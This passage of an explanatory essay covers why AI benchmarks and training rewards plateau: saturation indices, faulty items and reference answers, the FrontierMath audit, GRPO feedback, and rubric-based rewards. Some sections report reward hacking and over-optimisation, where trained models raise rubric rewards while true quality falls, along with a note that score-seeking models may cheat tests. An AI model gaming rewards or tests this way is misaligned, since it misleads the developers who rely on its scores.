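*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, argues against averaging the criteria because partial credit would reward fluent but useless work. For example, a financial model with the wrong discount rate is harmful however well the rest is written. *KWBench* therefore gives zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion. An answer that meets every mandatory criterion gets 0.40, plus up to 0.35 for meeting desirable criteria and up to 0.25 for ideal ones.

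This compromise keeps the all-or-nothing rule only for the few criteria that justify it. With three mandatory criteria, and a grader that still misjudges each criterion independently 5% of the time, a perfect answer would average about 83%. The score can also keep rising after a model has learned to avoid fatal errors.

### When credit stops at a reference

A program ten times faster than an expert's version usually gets the same point as one that barely matches it. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, studied how much information this kind of scoring discards. They re-scored existing results from several benchmarks in different ways and counted how many statistically distinct groups the top ten models formed. If all ten fall into one group, the benchmark can't separate any of them.

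Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contest problems that have no single right answer, so entrants compete for the best score. The official scoring has no cap and separates the top ten models into three groups. When the researchers instead gave a model one point for reaching the median human's score and zero otherwise, all ten tied. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, so the capped score hid real differences.

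Partial credit below the reference didn't help on ALE-Bench, but credit above it did. The table also shows three benchmarks that test how well models speed up software (AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency) or build machine-learning systems (MLE-bench):

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups with pass or fail | Groups with partial credit up to the reference | Groups with credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
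| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Giving credit for results better than the reference helped on the first two benchmarks but not on the others, where pass-or-fail scoring already separated the models. ALE-Bench has only 40 problems, so the count of three groups there is somewhat uncertain, but at least two groups appeared in 99.6% of random resamples of the problems.

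The usual response to a saturated benchmark is to make it harder. Dong and colleagues tested this by raising the pass mark on ALE-Bench to the contest winner's score. This separated the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem. A single pass mark separates models only when their ability is close to it. Using six pass marks per problem worked better, dividing the top ten newer models into three groups.

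Even the winning human's score can eventually be too low to serve as the top of a scoring scale. On one ALE-Bench problem, the winning human scored 566,997, and *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) lists a GPT-6 Astra entry at 589,508.

Dong and colleagues propose graded credit, which depends on how far a result is from a baseline and a reference:

score = min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base)/log(J_ref/J_base)))

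Here J is the measured result, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is the human or expert reference. Suppose the task is to speed up a program and an expert made it four times as fast. A model that matches the expert scores 1, one that doubles the original speed scores 0.5, and one that makes the program eight times as fast scores 1.5. A program that gives wrong results scores 0 regardless of speed.

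With the logarithm, doubling the speed on two tasks earns as much as quadrupling it on one. The logarithm also stops a few tasks from dominating the total. When the researchers gave credit in proportion to the ALE-Bench results, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total score, compared with 11% under the logarithm. The maximum of 3 limits the effect of weak references. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert had made the program only 0.1% faster, and without a maximum that task alone would have supplied a third of the total.

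Some benchmarks measure how well a model did but score only whether it passed. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the model has to speed up a database query. The test times the query but uses the result only to check whether it is fast enough. Dong and colleagues found such unused measurements in 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks and reran 13 of those tasks with four models. Three of the models tied on passes. All of their attempts at an investment portfolio optimisation task passed, but Claude Opus 5's typical program ran 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two models' programs ran about 1.3 times as fast.

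Such large differences on single tasks didn't produce a clear overall ranking. Graded credit separated only one of the tied pairs, and even that difference disappeared when the researchers counted only passing attempts. Each model had just three attempts per task.

Graded credit also requires a measurable quantity. Dong and colleagues found no suitable one in their samples of tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks, and a marketing plan or legal memo has none either. If the measure is speed, evaluators have to rerun the baseline and the reference on the same hardware as the model. The quantity must also be worth improving, and a user may not care whether a query takes ten milliseconds or one. A model that tries to raise its score may also look for ways to cheat the test.

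Graded credit would not have fixed every tie either. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, but the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 6.3 points. Stricter tests helped more here, rejecting 17.7% of the typical agent's passing patches and reducing the group tied for first place from 23 agents to five.

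## What score records and repeated attempts reveal

Rescoring answers with graded credit or a stricter grader requires the answers, and often an expert or a lot of computing. Evaluators who have only the existing scores can still learn something about a plateau. Scores for individual items and repeated attempts are the most informative, because they show where the model loses points.

### An index of saturation

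To study saturation across many benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each of 60 text-only benchmarks, such as age, number of items and who wrote them. They also collected the top five scores on each and combined these into an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and n is the number of items. R compares the gap between the two scores with its expected error. The index is 1 when all five models score the same, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

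Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n in their formula for sampling error, rather than by n as is usual, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. If the best model scores 80% on 500 items and the fifth scores 73%, their index is 0.74, which counts as high saturation, although a seven-point gap on 500 items is statistically significant by the usual formula. Dividing by n instead would give an index of 0.001.

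When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though the order from most to least saturated remained similar. Some allowance beyond sampling error is reasonable, because leaderboard scores also vary with the setup. Still, it is less certain that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated than that some are more saturated than others.

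Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, at 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those from the last two years. This difference wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors in an analysis of all the properties together. Benchmarks with more items had a lower index, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of items.

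Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age, but that may not last. One of these expert-made benchmarks was ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series.

Keeping the test data private made no visible difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on it. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

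Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong labels or contamination, and those 40 were saturated more often than the other 20. They were also about 20 months older on average, which gave critics more time to find the faults.

The index can detect a tie but not its cause. *FrontierMath Erdős*, an extreme case, consists of 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The index for these results is 0.78, which counts as high saturation.

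The index would also be 0.78 if four of the systems had instead solved all 68 problems and the fifth had missed two, because it depends on the gap between the scores and on s(1 − s), which is the same for 3% and 97%. These two cases are easy to tell apart from the scores. But if five models are tied at 80%, an evaluator has to look at which items the models fail to find out whether the other 20% are too hard or have wrong reference answers.

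### Items that strong models fail

Better models should pass an item more often if it tests the same ability as the rest of the benchmark. In this invented example, six models have attempted three items:

| Model's total score | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 50% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 60% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 70% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 80% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
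| 90% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Item A behaves as expected, but item B is suspicious because only the two weakest models pass it. Its reference answer may contain a common misconception that the stronger models don't share, or the grader may reject their more detailed answers. The correlation between passing an item and the total score, known as the item-total correlation, is 0.88 for A and −0.83 for B.

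*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* develops this idea into a method for finding faulty items. It starts from an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score contains all the information about its ability that the benchmark can give. If results on different items are also independent for a model of a given ability, the chance of passing an item follows the Rasch model from educational testing:

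P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − z))

If a more able model has a better chance on every item, items should never correlate negatively with each other or with the total score, so any item that does is worth checking.

The method uses three statistics. The first is the item-total correlation. The second is the item's average tetrachoric correlation with the other items, which treats each pass or fail as the result of an underlying continuous ability and estimates how strongly those abilities are related. The third is a scalability coefficient, which sums the item's covariances with all the others and compares the total with what chance would produce.

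The researchers first tried the statistics on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which people had already marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Reviewers could find invalid questions faster with any of the three statistics than with two simpler measures of disagreement between models. But each statistic missed some invalid questions, and the rate at which reviewers found new ones fell quickly as they went further down the list.

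They then applied the method to nine benchmarks, covering subjects including medicine and the Thai language, and had experts check the flagged questions. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. A reviewer who picked GSM8K questions at random would find a flaw about 9% of the time. The method therefore saves a lot of work, but a precision of 84% doesn't show how many flawed questions it missed.

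A sound question can also look faulty if the benchmark tests several abilities. For example, if the models that are best at mathematics are weak in Thai, a sound question in Thai will correlate negatively with the total score on a mostly mathematical test.

Item C in the table is the bigger problem when diagnosing a plateau. All six models fail it, so its scores don't vary and its item-total correlation is undefined. Yet items like C may be what keeps the top score from rising.

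In such cases, the models' answers are more useful than the record of passes and fails. If all the strong models give the same "wrong" answer, as they typically did on the GPQA Diamond questions that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged, the reference answer may be wrong. If five models each chose at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would all pick the same one only about 1% of the time. A chance match is almost impossible when the answer is a large integer.

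Models that give the same answer may share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the reference answer is wrong. Scattered answers don't prove that an item is sound either, because a question that leaves out necessary information would also produce them.

### What repeated attempts measure

A model may fail an item once and solve it on the next attempt, so repeated attempts show whether the model can't solve the item or only solves it unreliably. In October 2025, Epoch AI used repeated attempts to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve. FrontierMath contains several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to early research, and Tier 4 is research-level. The answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so a program can check them and a model is unlikely to guess them.

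The best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath had solved 29% of the problems. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI had GPT-5 attempt all 290 private problems in these tiers 32 times.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, but it is possible to estimate this chance from n attempts, of which c succeeded. The usual estimate is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success:

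pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one of 32 attempts succeeded, pass@16 is 50%, because a random 16 of the 32 have an even chance of including the success. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its items.

GPT-5's results were:

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
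| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Earlier experiments had suggested that each doubling of attempts adds about the same amount to the score, in which case enough attempts would eventually solve every problem. Here the gain shrank by about one point with each doubling. Epoch AI extrapolated that another doubling would add half a point and that the score would level off below 50%.

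Epoch AI then counted every problem that any model had solved in any of about 127 runs, including the 32 by GPT-5, and found 165 of 290, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, had solved 14 problems that no other system had. To the 57%, Epoch AI added seven percentage points for what GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might still solve with more attempts, and six for the other models, which gave a limit of 70%.

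That left 30% of the problems. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty, and by then it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. To be cautious, it assumed that 10% were faulty and concluded that the other 20% were probably sound problems that the models couldn't solve.

### Why a flat curve is ambiguous

A problem with a wrong reference answer and a very hard problem can both go unsolved in 32 attempts. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where a model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,000 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. In 32 attempts, it would almost certainly fail every time.

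A slightly better model that gets each step right 80% of the time would solve the problem on 11% of attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 97%, even though the problem seemed impossible for the old model. If the reference answer were wrong, neither model would pass unless it made the same mistake.

Epoch AI also picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This rules out many successes soon after the 32nd attempt, but the average success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt. The results are equally compatible with all ten reference answers being wrong.

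Different models mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the models had similar skills. But faulty problems would also increase the overlap, because they would limit every model to the same smaller set of problems it could pass.

A success is more informative than a failure. One accepted solution shows that a model can pass the item, unless it could easily have guessed the answer. Repeated attempts are nearly useless for this on four-option questions, because 32 random guesses will almost always include the answer marked correct.

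### What the audit changed

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a higher final count of 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, or 42% of the original 350. In Tiers 1 to 3, which the forecast had covered, the audit corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems, about four times the 10% allowance.

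The audit undermines the claim that about 20% of the problems were sound but too hard. It found 43% of the problems faulty, so the 30% that seemed out of reach could all have been faulty. The share of problems that at least one model had solved, 57%, equals the share in which the audit found no error, though this may be a coincidence. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the models of October 2025 had together solved almost every sound one.

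That is an extreme case, because some faulty problems could probably still be solved. A problem might omit a condition that most mathematicians would assume, yet have the right reference answer. If faults were equally common among solved and unsolved problems, about 53 of the 125 unsolved ones would be faulty, and the other 72 (a quarter of the set) would be sound. Faults are presumably more common among the unsolved problems, so the number of sound problems that no model had solved was probably between zero and 72. Epoch AI's 20%, or 58 problems, falls within that range, but the evidence no longer supports it over a much lower figure.

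The audit is consistent with the 70% limit, which may have been a correct estimate of the share of original reference answers the models could match with unlimited attempts. The mistake was to treat most of the remaining 30% as a measure of difficulty.

Scores are much higher on the corrected version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 is newer and better than the October models, so these results don't show that those models could have done as well.

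For Tier 4, a rough calculation shows that much of the rise must be real. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That is at most four of the 48 private problems in the original version. The audit corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 had missed all 12 corrected problems only because of the errors, it would have scored about 40% on the new version. Claude Fable 5 scored nearly 50 points higher than that.

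Part of the difference could come from the setup, because Epoch AI now allows a model ten times as much text per problem as it usually did in October 2025. But when Epoch AI tried a tenfold increase on GPT-5 at the time, the score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose only from 25% to 29%.

For Tiers 1 to 3, the direct test would be to give GPT-5 another 32 attempts at the corrected problems. If its pass@32 rose from 46% to, say, 75%, faulty problems would have caused most of the apparent limit, whereas a rise to only 50% would suggest that the limit came mostly from GPT-5 itself.

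Epoch AI had planned to interpret future gains in a similar way. It would treat a new model's gains as a sign of greater reliability if some model had already solved the problems, and of new ability if none had. The audit complicates this comparison because correcting a reference answer can also make an unsolved problem count as solved without any change in the models.

Repeated attempts eventually produced at least one accepted solution to every remaining Tier 4 problem. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a Chinese news report from September 2026, describes how GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI model had solved. Epoch AI, which had once suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades, now considers the tier saturated.

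GPT-6 Astra's own score was 97.6%, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems. Each problem has been solved by at least one model, so the one it missed can't be impossible.

An accepted answer doesn't guarantee a full solution. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's approach was close to his own. A grader that checks only the final number would accept a correct answer from either approach.

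### Why rankings often survive

Epoch AI reports that the FrontierMath audit raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. If errors affect every model alike, a better model still has a higher expected score under the formula for observed scores, even when all the scores are too low.

This may help explain why flawed benchmarks have been so useful. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, has studied how they drove progress despite their faults. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

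Rankings are less dependable when models are close to the ceiling. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong reference answers. Model A solves 940 of the 950 sound items and matches five of the wrong answers, so it scores 945. Model B solves 925 sound items but matches 25 of the wrong answers, perhaps because it memorised them, and scores 950. B ranks first even though it made 25 real mistakes and A made ten. If A had solved 700 sound items and B 600, B's 20-point advantage on the faulty items wouldn't have changed the order.

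Benchmark errors also seem to have changed the ranking of models on GSM8K. Among the models compared in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to second place when invalid questions were removed. Many models do very well on GSM8K, so a few questions can probably move a model past several others. On PHYBench, a faulty grader changed the ranking even though scores were far from the ceiling.

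## When training stalls for want of feedback

A faulty grader can hide improvement when it scores a finished model. If developers use the grader to train the model, its faults can also stop the model from improving, because the model learns only from differences between the scores its answers receive.

### How a model learns from graded answers

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the score that a model receives for an attempt. Many recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and the training program compares the answers with each other. Each answer's advantage is

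A_i = (r_i − mean(r))/sd(r)

where r_i is the answer's reward, and mean(r) and sd(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If seven are correct, they get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. But if all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

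For a model that is right half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers are all correct or all wrong. At 98% accuracy, 85% of groups are all correct (0.98⁸), so only 15% give any signal, although the model still gets one answer in fifty wrong. At 2% accuracy, 85% of groups are all wrong. Training therefore slows down at both very high and very low accuracy, even with a perfect checker.

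Now suppose that the checker also rejects 10% of correct answers, though it never accepts a wrong one. When the model is 98% accurate, the checker rejects the 2% of answers that are wrong and another 9.8% that are correct, so about 83% of its rejections are mistakes. The share of groups with mixed rewards rises from 15% to 63%, but in about three quarters of those groups all eight answers were correct, so the feedback comes entirely from the checker's errors and penalizes correct answers.

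When a checker rejects some correct answers, the harm depends on which ones it rejects. If it rejects a random 10% of them, a correct answer still gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0, so training over many groups still pushes the model in the right direction, though with a lot of added noise. If it always rejects answers written as fractions, the model learns to avoid fractions, or learns nothing from questions that need them.

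### When the checker rejects correct answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in mathematics. A small open model answered problems from a large training collection four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used program that compares answers by fixed rules, marked about 226,000 answers wrong. Two larger language models both judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) correct, and a manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. Prime Verifier's errors most often came from words in the answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

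The researchers then trained models on 5,000 difficult questions, sampling eight answers per question. On average, Prime Verifier falsely rejected about 20% of all answers. Early in training, it found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, while the language models judging the same answers found none for 35%. So on 15% of the questions, the model had solved the problem at least once but got no credit. This gap narrowed as training went on.

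To see how much the false rejections held models back, Xu and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions with two checkers. One was Prime Verifier alone. The other passed every answer that Prime Verifier rejected to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise false rejections. The final accuracies were:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
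|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The better checker helped a lot on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers picked because their answers are hard to check. On the three standard tests, it raised scores by less than a point on average, and two of the six scores fell.

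One explanation is that training can work despite many false rejections. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, measured Qwen2.5-7B at 60.8% on MATH before any such training. If the two test setups are comparable, training with the faulty checker had already produced most of the improvement.

But the standard tests may also have understated the benefit. Xu and colleagues graded them with the same rule-based checker, and used a language model only for HardVerify-Math. A model that had learned to give correct answers in forms the rules don't recognise would have lost points. Regrading the saved answers with a language model would show which explanation is right.

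The researchers also chose training questions on which false rejections had already occurred, so the effect on ordinary training is probably smaller.

Leaving out questions that are hard to check doesn't solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions with easily checked answers, it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, 5.6 points lower than after training on the harder-to-check questions with the faulty checker. The two sets differ in other ways too, but the noisy feedback evidently still helped.

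### When a score doesn't explain the mistake

Training can also stall when the rewards are mostly accurate. *Critique-GRPO* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, given a point for each correct answer, stopped improving after about 120 training steps. Neither longer training nor eight times as many training questions made a significant difference. Even the best version of the model failed all four attempts on 29% of the training questions. When every answer sampled for a question is wrong, the model gets no training signal from that question, so more training of the same kind does little to help.

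The researchers showed the stalled model its failed answers, added a comment, and asked it to try again. When told only that the solution was incorrect, the model fixed its answer on 7% of the questions. Adding the correct final answer to the comment made no difference. With a step-by-step critique written by a language model, it fixed 55%, even though only about 60% of the critiques were valid. The plain comment serves as a control, since it shows how often the model succeeds just by trying again.

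The researchers then built critiques into the training. If all the model's first answers to a question fail, it revises them using critiques, and the training program adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. One correct revision is enough to make the rewards in the group differ. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% on eight tests after this training, compared with 42.7% for the best method that used only scores. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from one test with 40 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also gained about four points.

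Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, almost matching the 68.3% it averaged with critiques from GPT-4o, which wrote them in the main experiments. This suggests that the models weren't just picking up knowledge from a stronger one. Qwen3-8B apparently had much of the necessary knowledge already, but a score alone didn't help it find the mistake.

In these runs, the models had critiques from the start. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with scores alone until it stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on corrected versions of its remaining failures. Its average rose from 41.2% to 43.2%. Critiques restarted learning, but the gain was about three times as large when the model had them throughout.

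### Rubrics that can't rank the best answers

Legal memos and short stories have no answer key, so developers increasingly use rubrics as rewards. Chen and colleagues trace this practice to 2023 and 2024, when rewards from automatic checks worked well for mathematics and code but open-ended tasks had no equivalent. An LLM judge marks each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If all answers in a group meet the same criteria, they get the same reward.

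Good answers tie in score more often than weak ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores from rubrics written by GPT-4.1 agreed with GPT-4.1's own direct choice between two answers. They agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% from a stronger one. The study counted ties as errors, so the 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics usually favoured the worse answer.

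Mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result is a model that gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. After training, 63% of the model's answers come from the tenth with the highest rewards, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. Confusing a bad answer with a terrible one therefore hardly matters, while errors in the top tenth affect most of what the model writes. This is another reason why training can tolerate a noisy grader, as long as the noise falls mainly on weak answers.

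*Chasing the Tail* also describes a way to improve the rubrics before training. GPT-4.1 compared strong answers from other models and added criteria that told them apart. For example, two good answers about a patient with serious symptoms received the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. With criteria from four such comparisons, agreement on the stronger pairs rose from 40.3% to 49.2%.

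The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and compared its answers to health questions with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. The trained model won 21.7% of comparisons after training with the original rubrics and 34.4% after training with rubrics refined on a varied set of strong answers. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, but the model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351.

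With the original rubrics, the model's win rate and benchmark scores peaked early, then fell quickly as training continued. The refined rubrics delayed the decline.

Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. They used another model as a stand-in for human judgement so that they could measure true quality cheaply. Beyond a certain point, the reward kept rising while true quality fell. This happened both in reinforcement learning and when a program picked the highest-reward answer out of many. According to *Chasing the Tail*, the standard remedy was to collect fresh human feedback and update the reward model periodically, which is slow and expensive.

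The same thing can happen when the judge gives credit for content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, trained Qwen3-8B on health conversations and found that its reward rose while its scores from three stronger judges fell. They then had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit, deleting everything one criterion required and leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively, so including the required content made surprisingly little difference.

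Rubrics can also reward an answer for what it includes and largely ignore what it should have left out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on including something. After training, answers met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but they met slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding something (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. This evidence is only correlational, but it fits a result in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), where training on fixed, human-written rubrics raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 46.4%. When corrected for answer length, the win rate stayed at 28%.

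### Replacing criteria during training

If a rubric stops separating answers because the model has learned to meet it, an obvious remedy is to change the rubric as the model improves. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for a small model learning to write video scripts. Whenever all eight scripts in a group got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 looked for remaining differences between them and replaced the criterion with a new one. It replaced at most three criteria at a time and left the rest of the rubric unchanged.

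In one case, all eight scripts covered every element of the request. The new criterion was whether the plot made sense, and a script that explained its ghost as a fear of failure got no marks because it left the supernatural events unexplained.

The replacements made the scores differ again in 78.2% of cases. Models trained this way averaged 75.8 out of 100 on a fixed set of quality measures, compared with 72.0 for models trained on fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, so the scores might be biased towards the kind of script it tends to favour. However, five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method produced each one, and they preferred the new method's script in 38 pairs and the other in 13.

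New criteria that took marks off for a flaw raised the average by 3.8 points, compared with 2.0 for those that gave marks for a desirable quality. The flaw-based criteria also stayed useful for longer. In the second pass through the training questions, 24.5% of the flaw-based criteria that appeared unchanged again gave all eight scripts full marks, compared with 34.1% of the other kind.

Changing the rubric doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier rubric-updating methods to the same task, and both did slightly worse than fixed rubrics, by 1.2 and 1.6 points. They had an interest in showing that their own method was better, but the result is plausible because an update can remove criteria that still distinguish between answers.

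Rezaei and colleagues kept every original criterion and added new ones, which a language model found by comparing the current model's answers with those of an earlier version. On held-out questions with fixed human-written rubrics, scores rose from 61.0 to 63.2 on general questions and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones. Most of this gain didn't depend on following the model's progress, since adding criteria based only on the original model's answers gave 62.9 and 40.9. The comparisons helped more on AlpacaEval, where the win rate was 55.0% with them and 48.1% without, though correcting for length cut the difference to about a point.

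In *MetaRubric*, by contrast, the timing of the changes seems to have mattered a great deal. Fan and Yoon revised criteria and weights in stages, and had the judge check that each answer contained the required content. This training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard from 8.8% to 13.0%. Starting again from the untrained model and using the final rubric throughout raised it to only 9.0%, while ordinary training with the original rubric raised it to 10.6%. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria aimed at mistakes a model makes late in training may be of little use early on. But they ran each experiment only once, and differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

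### Separating the grader from the feedback

Two experiments can show whether poor feedback caused a stall. In the first, researchers make two copies of the stalled model and continue training one with the old grader and the other with a better one. In the second, they keep the same grader but change the feedback, for example by adding critiques to the scores. Both experiments need a separate test with a grader that wasn't used in training, because otherwise the researchers can't tell a better model from one that has adapted to its grader.

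Tian and colleagues ran a version of the first experiment. When their program first revised a rubric shared by all questions of one type, they split training into two branches with the same starting model and the same order of questions. One branch kept the old rubric and the other used the new one. The branch with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty. Since only the rubric differed, this is good evidence that it affected learning, though the lead is small and comes from three pairs of runs. The experiment also doesn't show that a new rubric can end a plateau, because the split came after only 16 to 22 steps, when the models were still improving.

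*Critique-GRPO* comes close to the second experiment. In one version of the training, the critique said only that the answer was incorrect, which is the same information as a reward of zero. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.6% with this version and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques, so the content of the critiques added about 2.5 points. The version with uninformative critiques still beat the best score-only method by two points, and that gain must have come from other changes to the training.

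A breakdown of the method suggests the critiques contributed even less. Adding them raised the average by 0.6 points, while giving more weight to unusual wording in the revised answers raised it by 3.1. But this weighting requires revised answers, so its effect can't be completely separated from that of the critiques.

If neither a better grader nor better feedback helps, the limit is more likely in the model or the training method. The stalled Qwen2.5-7B still failed 45% of its hardest questions after receiving step-by-step critiques. Some of these questions may be too hard for a model of its size. But about 40% of the critiques were invalid, and some reference answers may have been wrong, so the failures aren't yet good evidence that the model had reached its limit.

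## Checking a plateau step by step, and cases where the model was the limit

A failed item is evidence of a model's limit only after someone has ruled out faults in the item, the grader and the setup. Eight checks cover most of these faults. The first ones take the least work because they use existing scores and answers. A plateau often has several causes, so finding one fault isn't a reason to stop.

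### Are the top models tied?

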